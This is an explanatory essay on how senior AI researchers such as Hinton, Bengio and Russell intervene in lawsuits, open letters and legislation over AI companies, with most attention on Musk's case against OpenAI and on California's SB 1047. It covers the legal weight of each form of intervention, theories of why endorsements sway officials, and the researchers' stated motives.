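# AI Scientists in Lawsuits, Open Letters and Lawmaking over AI Companies, and Whether They Change Outcomes

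## Who intervenes, in what form, and why influence is hard to prove

In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, publicly supported an effort to stop OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from changing its corporate structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now wanted to hand control of its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, was suing to block the change, and news outlets described Hinton as siding with Musk. Gizmodo's headline was *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

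Hinton's involvement was narrower. He gave a statement to Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, which printed it in a press release (Encode, 2024) about a brief it had filed in Musk's case. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) backs only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring. Neither the motion nor the attached brief names Hinton. The closest reference is a line about recent Nobel winners who had signed a statement on AI risk. Hemmadi (2025), in *Hinton blasts OpenAI’s bid to become for-profit firm*, described the link more carefully, saying that Hinton backed Encode and that Encode's brief backed Musk's side. The judge had the brief on her docket, but she had no particular reason to read the press release containing Hinton's statement.

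Hinton is one of a few senior AI researchers whose names recur in lawsuits, open letters and lawmaking over AI companies. Whether their support changes what courts, regulators and legislators decide depends partly on who they are and a good deal on the form it takes.

### The scientists and their ties

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Google bought his start-up for $44 million, as Fortune (2024) reported, and he worked at Google from 2013 to 2023. Some of his ties to the company continued after he left. Google gave $10 million for a professorship in his name, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. By contrast, the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) describes a US$700,000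 gift from the Good Ventures foundation to support his public work on AI safety.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. He also leads the science at LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI systems that are safe by design. The World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio* profile lists the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Founders Pledge among the nonprofit's backers, and LawZero says it has raised more than $35 million.

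Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He testified for Musk against OpenAI in 2026 at $5,000 an hour, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

LeCun, a professor at New York University, was Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* profile. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) names Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among its investors. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the current era of AI. She shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with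 Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and others. She was also a chief scientist at Google Cloud and co-founded the start-up World Labs in 2024. Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and the teaching company Coursera, and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He also started the investment firm AI Fund and joined Amazon's board in 2024.

In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest AI developers take steps against catastrophic risks, while LeCun, Li and Ng opposed it. All six have some stake in the debate. A founder of an AI company may gain from light regulation, and a researcher whose institute depends on safety grants may gain when the public takes the risks seriously. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

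### What each form counts for in law

An intervention is a public act by which a scientist tries to affect a dispute or a rule. Interventions range from two sentences in a press release to a day of court testimony. These forms differ greatly in legal weight, and the table orders them from weakest to strongest in a US court.

| Form | Who must read or hear it | Is it evidence in court? | Can the other side cross-examine the author? |
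|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | No one | Generally not, if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true | No |
| Open letter | No one, including the people it addresses | Same as a press statement | No |
| Letter to a regulator | Usually no one, though a federal agency writing a formal rule must consider relevant comments | Same as a press statement, but the regulator may act on it | No |
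| Amicus brief | No one, unless the judge accepts it; she may then use it or ignore it | No, it is argument | No |
| Sworn declaration | The judge deciding the motion it supports | Often yes before trial; at trial, usually only if the author testifies | Not on paper, but the other side can often question the author under oath |
| Expert testimony | The judge or jury trying the case | Yes, if the judge admits it | Yes |

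The hearsay rule is the obstacle to using statements and letters as evidence. Under the federal definition, which Indiana University's law school reproduces, hearsay is a statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts, and that its maker did not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing. An open letter fits that definition even if a thousand professors sign it.

Judges apply the hearsay rule to state officials as well as professors. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, excluded press releases about how the attorneys general of California and Delaware had handled the restructuring. (An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities and can sue companies on the public's behalf.) She ruled that the releases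 were hearsay, noting that nobody from either office was going to testify and face cross-examination.

A regulator has more freedom than a judge in how to treat a letter. An attorney general deciding whether to challenge a charity's plans isn't running a trial, so she can act on a letter that no judge would admit as evidence, or ignore it.

An amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, is a more direct way to reach the court. The US Supreme Court has let anyone file one without permission since January 2023, according to the Daily Journal, but most lawsuits against AI companies start in trial courts, where the judge decides whether to accept one. Burroughs (2025), in *Order Denying Motion to File Amicus Brief*, pointed out that the federal rules for civil cases don't provide for such briefs, and thought a trial judge should "go slow" in accepting one over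 a party's objection. Judges in the district that heard Musk's case have been more welcoming. Hamilton (2020), in *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Brief for Amici Curiae*, asked only whether the brief would be useful or otherwise desirable to the court.

Once a judge accepts an amicus brief, it joins the court record and the judge can consider its arguments, as Fortune (2025) noted when twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file one in Musk's case. But the brief does not prove any facts. Law360's *Federal Judges Amici Invitation Is A Good Idea With Caveats* (2023) defends that limit because the parties in a trial court, unlike those in an appeals court, are still building the evidence. The forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* quotes a footnote in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers turned the former employees away partly because their brief contained "factual assertions".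 She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, and the post suggests timing as another explanation, since Encode addressed a pending motion and the employees tried to file after she had dealt with it. Both the limit and the ruling are a problem for scientists, who know the facts about the technology better than the lawyers do, because an amicus brief is a poor way to establish disputed facts.

Scientists can give a court facts in a sworn declaration, which they sign under penalty of perjury. A judge can rely on it when deciding, for example, whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting while the case is still open. Signing exposes a scientist to prosecution for lying and possibly to questioning by the other side.

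### The test for expert opinion

Ordinary witnesses mostly tell a court what they saw or did. An expert witness, a specialist whom a party calls, may give an opinion on what to conclude from the facts, so the judge screens that opinion first if the other side objects.

For most of the twentieth century the screen was agreement among specialists. A 1923 decision, *Frye v. United States*, made "general acceptance" in the relevant field the test, and under it, as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) puts it, a judge could essentially count heads. In 1993 the Supreme Court rejected that as the sole test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. Judges now have to examine the reasoning themselves. The Court gave them five things to consider:

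- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- how widely the field accepts it

The current Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets conditions for admitting expert testimony. The witness must have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the witness must also show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, has enough facts or data behind it and uses reliable methods, and that the witness has applied those methods reliably to the case. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the drafting committee's reporter, explains that the phrase "more likely than not" was added because too many judges had been leaving gaps in the basis for an expert's opinion for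 the jury to weigh.

Fame alone therefore isn't enough. When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court, the judges complained that they had received only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability, which is roughly what an open letter offers, and they excluded the testimony.

Russell's testimony shows how the rule applies to an AI scientist. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI did not dispute his credentials at the March 2026 hearing but argued that his opinions were simply personal views. Gonzalez Rogers admitted three of his four opinions. He could tell the jury that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks without more investment in understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks)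 despite the dangers. She found that his long experience in the field and his evidence of massive private investment were a sufficient basis for the opinion about incentives.

The judge excluded the fourth opinion, that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them. She wrote that an expert can't serve as a conduit for hearsay and that figures like these risked unfairly prejudicing the jury. She did not rule that the risk is unreal, but she did not let this expert present to the jury the central claim of the best-known open letters.

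Experts admitted to testify also face cross-examination, unlike those who write open letters. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026), OpenAI's questioning narrowed the legal relevance of Russell's testimony because he was there to describe industry-wide pressures and had not assessed OpenAI's own safety policies.

### Why an insider's words go further

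A party cannot use the hearsay rule to keep its own statements out of evidence. According to teaching notes from Indiana University, companies speak only through people, so statements by a chief executive or an authorised spokesperson count as the company's. The rule, as Indiana University gives it, also covers statements that employees make, while employed, about matters within the scope of their jobs.

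Encode's brief quoted the statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which both Hinton and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed. The hearsay rule would stop Musk's lawyers from offering Hinton's signature to prove that the risk is real, but it would not stop them from offering Altman's against him, because he was a defendant.

Timing also matters, because a researcher who resigns to speak freely makes later statements as an outsider, and a court will usually need that person to testify. In the same pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had left. Two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, answered lawyers' questions under oath before the trial. The judge allowed their testimony about an article in The Economist because they had written it. She excluded the parts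 of McCauley's testimony that quoted a Wall Street Journal article, which no trial witness had written.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Legal standing determines whether a decision maker may rely on a scientist, but it is harder to establish whether the decision maker did so and whether it mattered.

Outcomes in these disputes have many causes. While OpenAI was trying to restructure, Musk was suing it, two attorneys general were negotiating with it, former employees were asking to be heard in court, and Encode and several scientists were campaigning. If OpenAI made a concession, any of them could claim credit for it.

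Scientists also tend to join disputes late. When Encode published Hinton's statement, Musk had already asked for the injunction and the court had already set a hearing for 14 January 2025. Russell was in the courtroom because a wealthy litigant had hired him. Disputes that attract famous researchers are therefore already unusual in their press coverage and the quality of their lawyers, and a simple comparison with other disputes would credit the researchers with effects of the publicity. A decision maker may also cite an expert to support a choice she has already made, as when a governor who intends to veto a bill finds a professor who opposes it.

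The effect of a scientist's intervention is the difference between the outcome with it and the counterfactual, the outcome that would have occurred without it. In any single case, only one of the two occurs. Researchers get around this by studying many cases or by running randomised experiments, where chance decides who receives the expert's message. For a single case, they use process tracing, which means working out which documents and steps a causal claim predicts and then looking for them.

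The strength of evidence that a scientist influenced a decision depends on how much more likely that evidence would be if he had influenced it than if he hadn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a letter moved a regulator. The regulator then quotes the letter in a press release, which she would do 60 percent of the time if it had persuaded her and 40 percent of the time if she only wanted to defend a decision she would have made anyway. The chance rises to about 14 percent. Suppose instead that dated drafts of the settlement show a clause in the letter's own wording appearing the week after the letter arrived. If that would happen 30 percent of the time with influence and 1 percent without, the chance rises to about 77 percent. Even then, the drafts link the letter only to that clause, and the regulator might have reached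 much the same settlement without the letter.

Claims of influence can therefore rest on four rising levels of evidence:

1. People noticed the intervention. For a claim about a decision, the person deciding has to be among them.
2. The decision maker cited it, in a ruling, a letter, a speech or a veto message.
3. The decision maker adopted its specific request. "Take safety seriously" is too vague to test. A request that nobody else was making tests the claim best.
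4. The outcome would have differed without it.

The levels don't always come in order. A regulator can happen to do what a scientist requested without having heard of the request, or can cite a scientist at length while doing the opposite of what they asked. Hinton's December 2024 statement plainly reached the press, but the court's acceptance of Encode's brief is not evidence that the statement reached the judge, because the brief doesn't name Hinton.

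## Theories of why a scientist's endorsement should or should not matter

Economists, psychologists and political scientists have theories for four ways an official might respond to a scientist's endorsement, and the theories differ on when a famous name should matter. Suppose an attorney general reads Hinton's statement about OpenAI. She might learn something about AI from it, or his Nobel Prize might sway her without teaching her anything. She might have already made up her mind and use the statement to defend her choice. Or the statement might prompt her to look at OpenAI's plans without affecting what she then decides.

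### Endorsement as information

The simplest theory is that scientists know more about AI than officials do, so officials learn from their objections. How much an official should learn from an objection depends more on how selectively the scientist objects than on how eminent the scientist is.

In an example with invented numbers, an official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a restructuring endangers a charity's purpose. A scientist has an 80 percent chance of objecting if it does and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. In 100 such situations, the scientist would object in 32 of the 40 where the purpose is endangered and in 24 of the 60 where it isn't. The purpose is therefore endangered in 32 of the 56 situations where the scientist objects, so an objection should raise the official's estimate to about 57 percent.

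Another scientist, who may be just as learned, objects to nearly everything AI companies do. He would object with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so his objection raises a listener's confidence in the claim only from 40 to 43 percent. His silence would change it more, lowering it to 31 percent.

Now suppose a scientist who objects would lose his job or face hostile questioning under oath. He objects with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, so his objection raises her confidence in the claim to 80 percent. His objection is stronger evidence only because these consequences deter him more when the claim is false. If they halved the first scientist's probabilities of objecting, to 0.4 and 0.2, his objection would again take her to 57 percent.

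A change in belief also has to be large enough to change a decision. If she challenges any restructuring that she thinks is more likely than not to do harm, the first scientist changes her decision and the habitual objector doesn't. If she had started by putting the chance of harm at 10 percent, even the first scientist would have raised her estimate only to 18 percent. On this theory, scientists should matter mostly in close cases.

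### When the scientist wants something

Officials know that scientists who speak out usually want a particular outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender whose message, which may be vague, goes to a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

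Suppose the danger from a restructuring is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An official wants her conditions to be exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and a scientist wants them 0.1 stricter. If she took his figure at face value, he would add 0.1 to it, and she knows this, so an exact figure is useless to her. He can still credibly tell her whether the danger is above or below 0.3. She then picks the middle of the range he reports, which is 0.15 if he says below and 0.65 if he says above. When the danger is exactly 0.3, he would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by misreporting. If he wanted conditions 0.25 stricter than she did, he couldn't credibly tell her anything. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally, under some further assumptions, that messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

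In this example, a cautious scientist's reassurances are more precise than his warnings. If he calls the danger low, the official can rule out everything above 0.3, but if he calls it high, most of the range remains possible. If a researcher wants looser rules than the official does, his warnings are more precise than his reassurances. This is a reason, separate from the hearsay rule, for Encode's brief to quote Sam Altman on extinction.

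The model applies to talk that carries no penalty and that nobody can check, which describes most press statements and open letters. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with older ones in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Sworn testimony is closer to the older models because witnesses face perjury penalties and cross-examination. An official should therefore learn more from a day of Russell's testimony than from his signature on an open letter.

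### What a long list of signatures adds

If a second scientist of the first type also objects, the official's belief should rise from 57 to 73 percent. Ten such objectors would take her above 99 percent. These figures hold only if the scientists are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, one scientist's objection wouldn't help predict another's. If the second scientist always copies the first, the official should stay at 57 percent. If he copies half the time and otherwise judges for himself, she should reach 63 percent.

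Signatories' opinions can depend on one another even if nobody copies anyone else. Signatories may have trained in the same laboratories or read the same few papers, and organisers tend to recruit through friends. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) uses "core-set" for the scientists working directly on a disputed question, often only a dozen people. Core-set members constantly hear each other's counter-arguments and are slow to become certain. Scientists further out become certain sooner because they learn of the dispute through colleagues, journals and the media, which simplify it. The last thousand people to sign a letter may therefore be repeating the views of the first ten with more confidence.

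The scientists who declined to sign an open letter also matter, but the letter doesn't list them. Suppose a hundred scientists of the third type, who have something to lose by objecting, could have signed, and that about 30 would sign if the claim were true and about 5 if it were false. A letter with five names would then be evidence against the claim, even if a newspaper reported that five leading scientists were worried.

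Opposing endorsements can also cancel each other out. If an equally reliable researcher says the restructuring is fine, the official's estimate falls from 57 percent back to 40. Six leading researchers split evenly over SB 1047, so a legislator who rated them all equally and knew nothing of their reasons should have kept her original view.

An official who wants to learn can learn more from a few people who reached the same view by different routes, especially if they usually disagree, than from a long list of people from one camp. A thousand signatures may still show that a position has organised support, which is a political fact rather than a technical one.

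### Endorsement as credibility

Psychologists have long known that the same argument can be more persuasive when it is attributed to a different source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students booklets of short articles on four current controversies, with a source named at the end of each. One article was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students were told that the article came from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, while others were told that the same article came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

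The researchers asked for the students' opinions five days before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later. Across the four topics, a net 23 percent of cases moved towards the article's position when most students trusted the source, against 6.6 percent when most distrusted it. The figures were 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The students learned about as many facts from either kind of source, so the name affected how readily they accepted what they read.

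Prior opinion mattered about as much as the source's name. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72 percent thought a trusted source had justified its conclusion, compared with 51 percent for a distrusted one. Among those who had disagreed or had no view, the figures were 50 and 37 percent.

Hovland and Weiss's findings are hard to apply to Hinton. Their main analysis used 61 students, and every article was attributed to a source, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name made the arguments more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made them less so. An official reading about OpenAI is more likely to compare Hinton with an unknown policy analyst who makes the same argument than with a source like *Pravda*. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources had also disappeared after four weeks, when the net change in opinion was about 12 percent for trusted sources and 14 percent for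 distrusted ones. The researchers thought readers had stopped connecting the arguments with the source. They did not expect this when a person and a position are so closely linked that one brings the other to mind, which is probably true of Hinton and the dangers of AI.

The theories of credibility and information overlap, since it is sensible to trust Oppenheimer over *Pravda* about submarines. They differ when a source's name persuades people more than the source's knowledge or impartiality warrants.

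Scientists can lose their impartiality by speaking out. The political scientist Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles for them. A pure scientist stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, and an honest broker sets out the range of options. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from 4S, a society of researchers who study science, cites the climate scientist James Hansen's claim that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy as an example of advocacy. Under Pielke's scheme, Hinton was an advocate when he backed Encode, and so was LeCun when he opposed SB 1047. Bengio's work for the UN panel is closer to brokering, though he also advocates.

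Pielke considers open advocacy a noble role in a democracy. He mainly objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it followed from the science. He also argues that when scientists line up with political camps, politics overshadows the science. If he is right, an endorsement could work today and make the next one less persuasive. In a later newsletter, Pielke recommends leaving arbitration and brokering to committees, because any individual has biases and gaps in knowledge.

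### Endorsement as political cover

Officials can also use experts without learning anything from them. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes three reasons a public body might draw on research: to do its job better, to look like the kind of body that consults experts and so deserves its powers, or to gain support against opponents for a position it already holds. The third is what people usually mean by political cover.

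Boswell expects officials to seek expert backing to defend their positions on contested questions when both sides agree that evidence should settle them. When the conflict is over values, popular support matters more. A computer scientist's endorsement should therefore matter more in a dispute over whether a safety test works than in one over how much risk society should accept.

Her signs for telling the motives apart are useful for AI disputes. Officials who want to improve their decisions follow the research closely and don't much care whether anyone notices that they use it. Those who want cover pick the findings that suit them, pay little attention to the methods and publicise the research selectively. If a regulator privately sends a scientist a list of technical questions, she is probably trying to learn from him, even if she never mentions him again. A governor who names a professor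 in a veto message without ever consulting her is more likely to want cover.

It is unclear how common this is. Boswell calls her study a "plausibility probe". She tested her ideas on the part of the European Commission that handles immigration, which she chose because conditions there favoured symbolic uses of research.

A scientist's endorsement can change an outcome without changing an official's mind, by giving her political cover. She may already want to oppose OpenAI but fear looking ignorant beside its engineers, so she may not dare to act until a Turing Award winner agrees with her. But one scientist's endorsement matters less when others could provide the same cover. SB 1047 had three famous researchers on each side, so a politician who lost any one of them could still have quoted another.

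### Endorsement as a way onto the agenda

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of why governments take up some problems and ignore others. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it as three streams that run separately through a political system: problems that people recognise, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet in a short-lived "policy window". A crisis can open a window, and so can a "policy entrepreneur", someone who works to bring the three streams together.

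A scientist could influence which questions get attention without influencing the answers. In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) say that communities of experts define problems and other groups supply policy tools. Kingdon, by contrast, placed academics mostly among the hidden participants who shape the alternatives, and thought that visible participants, such as politicians, set the agenda. A Nobel laureate whose warnings make headlines around the world is visible, so he might help set the agenda or shape the alternatives.

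Drawing attention to an issue doesn't guarantee a law. Signé describes later work that splits Kingdon's window into one that produces a proposal and another in which the proposal has to survive vetoes and party bargaining. He also reports that Schiff (2024) found that public attention to AI on social media preceded attention in Congress, but only when people discussed AI's economic side, not its ethics. If that pattern holds, a scientist who alarms the public about catastrophe won't necessarily get Congress to take up the issue.

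Scientists also compete with others for influence. Signé cites research on how the largest technology companies promote some problems over others and present themselves as the solution. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, recalls a time when a small group of scientific advisers had real influence and concludes that the individual scientist's voice is now "lost in the din".

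The agenda theory fits legislators and attorneys general, who choose many of the problems they work on, better than trial judges, who have to rule on the motions that the parties file. The table lists where each theory predicts the largest effect and what would count against it.

| Theory | Where a scientist should matter most | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Close decisions on technical questions, when the scientist rarely objects | Officials react as strongly to a scientist who always objects |
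| Credibility | Among people who trust the scientist, soon after they hear the message | The same argument from an unknown author persuades just as well |
| Political cover | Contested decisions that evidence is supposed to settle | Officials reverse a settled position after consulting the scientist |
| Agenda setting | Bodies that choose their own topics | Attention stays flat, or decisions shift without any rise in attention |

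More than one theory can be true of the same letter. It might inform one legislator, give political cover to another and lead a third to hold a hearing.

### Does expertise in neural networks carry over?

A common objection to AI scientists' interventions is that the disputes are mostly about matters outside AI science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne uses the title phrase for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence, and he argues that we should doubt their reliability there. His example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning write that Pauling championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Collins and Evans write more bluntly that scientists have "nothing special to offer" on public technical decisions outside their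 own specialisms.

Deciding whether OpenAI's restructuring endangered its charitable purpose requires several kinds of expertise. What a charity's directors owe to its purpose is a legal question, what the nonprofit's stake was worth is a question of valuation, and whether investors would push the company to cut corners on safety is a question of economics and management. AI researchers know most about how dangerous the systems could become and whether anyone can yet control them.

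Hinton's objection should not change a well-informed official's view of the legal question. He is equally likely to object whether the lawyers' answer is yes or no, so the two probabilities in the Bayesian example are equal and she stays at 40 percent. If his name sways her anyway, credibility or cover is the better explanation. The same applies to researchers on the other side who predict that a safety law will drive away start-ups, because that is an economic forecast.

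It is harder to tell whether a scientist's expertise extends to forecasts about AI. Knowing how neural networks learn helps a scientist judge what is possible, but it doesn't make them good at estimating dates or probabilities. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award for work on the same technology, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. Collins and Evans point out that politics moves faster than scientific consensus, so officials have to decide whom to count as an expert before the experts agree.

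A scientist's endorsement can matter because some disputes depend on technical facts. A bill that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities makes sense only if such tests can work, and most legislators can't judge that alone. The forum post *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* discusses Ballantyne's category of "hybridized" questions, which need several fields at once, such as how to move America's electricity grids to renewables. Experts from different fields can answer those together. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers (experts who judge questions outside their own field) are justified more often than most philosophers have recognised if they have relevant skills and evidence, provided they also know how and to whom they should defer. An AI scientist and a charity lawyer who write jointly to an attorney general have a better claim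 to be heard than either would alone.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) discusses the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts who testify outside their field should qualify what they say if listeners might take it for expert testimony. Judge Gonzalez Rogers admitted Russell's opinion about the incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence even though it was arguably as much economics as computer science, so she did not treat the limits of his field as decisive.

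In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to assign intellectual territory in the first place, and says Ballantyne neglects the possible benefits of crossing into someone else's. Nobody has a long-established claim to the governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so if everyone kept to their own field, parts of the subject would have no experts.

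Collins and Evans define who counts as an expert without relying on titles. They distinguish contributory expertise, enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. They also count people who gained specialist knowledge through experience but have no formal qualification. By that standard, the best experts on whether commercial pressure had weakened safety work inside OpenAI were probably its current and former staff, including the twelve former employees whose brief the judge declined to accept.

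## What scientists say about why they speak out or refuse

Hinton has explained his public warnings many times since 2023, and his explanation has shifted a little. Other researchers have given their reasons in essays, interviews and surveys. These accounts are the most direct evidence of motive, though the people giving them want to be believed.

### Hinton's reasons since 2023

Hinton left Google in May 2023, when he was 75. The New York Times ran an interview with him about the dangers of AI, and he worried that readers would think he had quit to attack his employer. He posted a correction on Twitter, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported. He added that the company "has acted very responsibly", according to B&T's *If I Hadn't Done It,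 Somebody Else Would Have*.

He had also changed his mind about the technology. He used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. In a 2025 podcast interview, he described a "eureka month or two" near the end of his time at Google (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). One of the company's language models, PaLM, explained why a joke was funny, an ability he had long treated as a sign of real understanding. His work on low-energy hardware had also made him notice that digital systems have an advantage over people, because two copies of a neural network can share what they learn by copying the strengths of their connections, while people have to put what they learn into sentences.

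In the same interview he said that he left Google mainly because he wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed, and that he only chose the exact timing so he could speak freely at a conference. This is compatible with his 2023 account, and Sara Brown of MIT Sloan reported his age as a reason soon after he left. But in 2023 he said that he couldn't speak freely while Google was paying him, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reported. By 2025 he was saying that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and that he had censored himself because it felt wrong to damage his employer, a kind of silence that whistleblower laws would do little to prevent.

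The later account also makes Hinton's resignation weaker evidence, because a warning is more informative when the speaker gives something up to make it. Hinton was ready to retire and had an offer to stay, so he gave up less by speaking out than the headlines about his resignation suggested.

Hinton's earlier silence was also misleading, because he was already worried about AI. Two open letters about it had circulated that spring, and he told The New York Times that he hadn't signed either because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

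Hinton may have been honest and still mistaken about his motives, as people often are. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A scientist who says an argument convinced him may similarly overlook the influence of a colleague who pressed it on him or an interviewer who happened to call.

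### The Nobel Prize and after

In *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), a telephone interview with the Nobel Prize's website in October 2024, Hinton said he hoped the prize would make him "more credible". He was referring to the scientific question of whether language models understand what they say, which linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky deny. By December he was saying the prize would also be useful when he talked about AI risks, because "It will make people take me more seriously", as quoted in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* (2024).

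Winning the Nobel Prize did not add to Hinton's knowledge of AI. If officials started to listen to him more because of it, that would support the theory that scientists influence officials through their credibility over the theory that they do so through the information they provide. But AI was also becoming more important to officials for other reasons, which makes the prize's effect hard to isolate.

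Hinton used the prize to criticize OpenAI almost immediately. Hetzner (2024) reports in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton* that he criticized the company's chief executive just over a minute into his remarks. In the telephone call, he had said that governments should stop companies like OpenAI from putting safety research "on the back burner". In his *Banquet speech* (2024) that December, he said there was now evidence that companies chasing short-term profits would not make safety their top priority. Encode published his statement about the restructuring the same month. Whoever made the first approach, Hinton was repeating an opinion he already held.

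In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton spent more of his time talking to lawmakers. In February he appeared before a Canadian Senate committee, whose chair introduced him as the "Godfather of AI" (Senate of Canada, 2026). *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he told American state legislators that summer not to accept the technology industry's case against regulation. In September he briefed US senators in private and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act.

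Hinton has asked governments for different things at different times. In 2024 he asked them to make companies spend more on safety research. After the Senate briefing, he said that the government needed independent evaluators to test models, and that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Two months later, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) placed him firmly among those who want to slow everything down. He had also told The Guardian that people might have been better off never developing AI (Booth, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). An official could do most of this without contradiction, but Hinton's requests vary so much that it is easy to find something he wanted in almost any new rule.

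### Bengio and Russell

Bengio describes a similar change of mind. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, persuaded him it might be much closer. In a 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had known the arguments about AI's risks for years but hadn't reacted sooner because it is hard for researchers to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm. He has also said he worries about the world his children and grandchild will live in.

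Russell had no such conversion. He and Peter Norvig had already asked in their 1995 textbook what would happen if AI research succeeded, and in *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that machines pursuing fixed objectives would become dangerous as they grew more capable. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, made the problem more urgent for him. When he asked Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who had studied the model, whether it had developed internal goals, Bubeck answered, "We have no idea".

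People who already knew Russell's views learned little about the risk from his signature on the 2023 letters. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind were more informative because they had worked on the technology for decades without raising this alarm. By October 2026, both men had signed so many warnings that another signature from either was almost certain, and therefore less informative.

### Signing without agreeing

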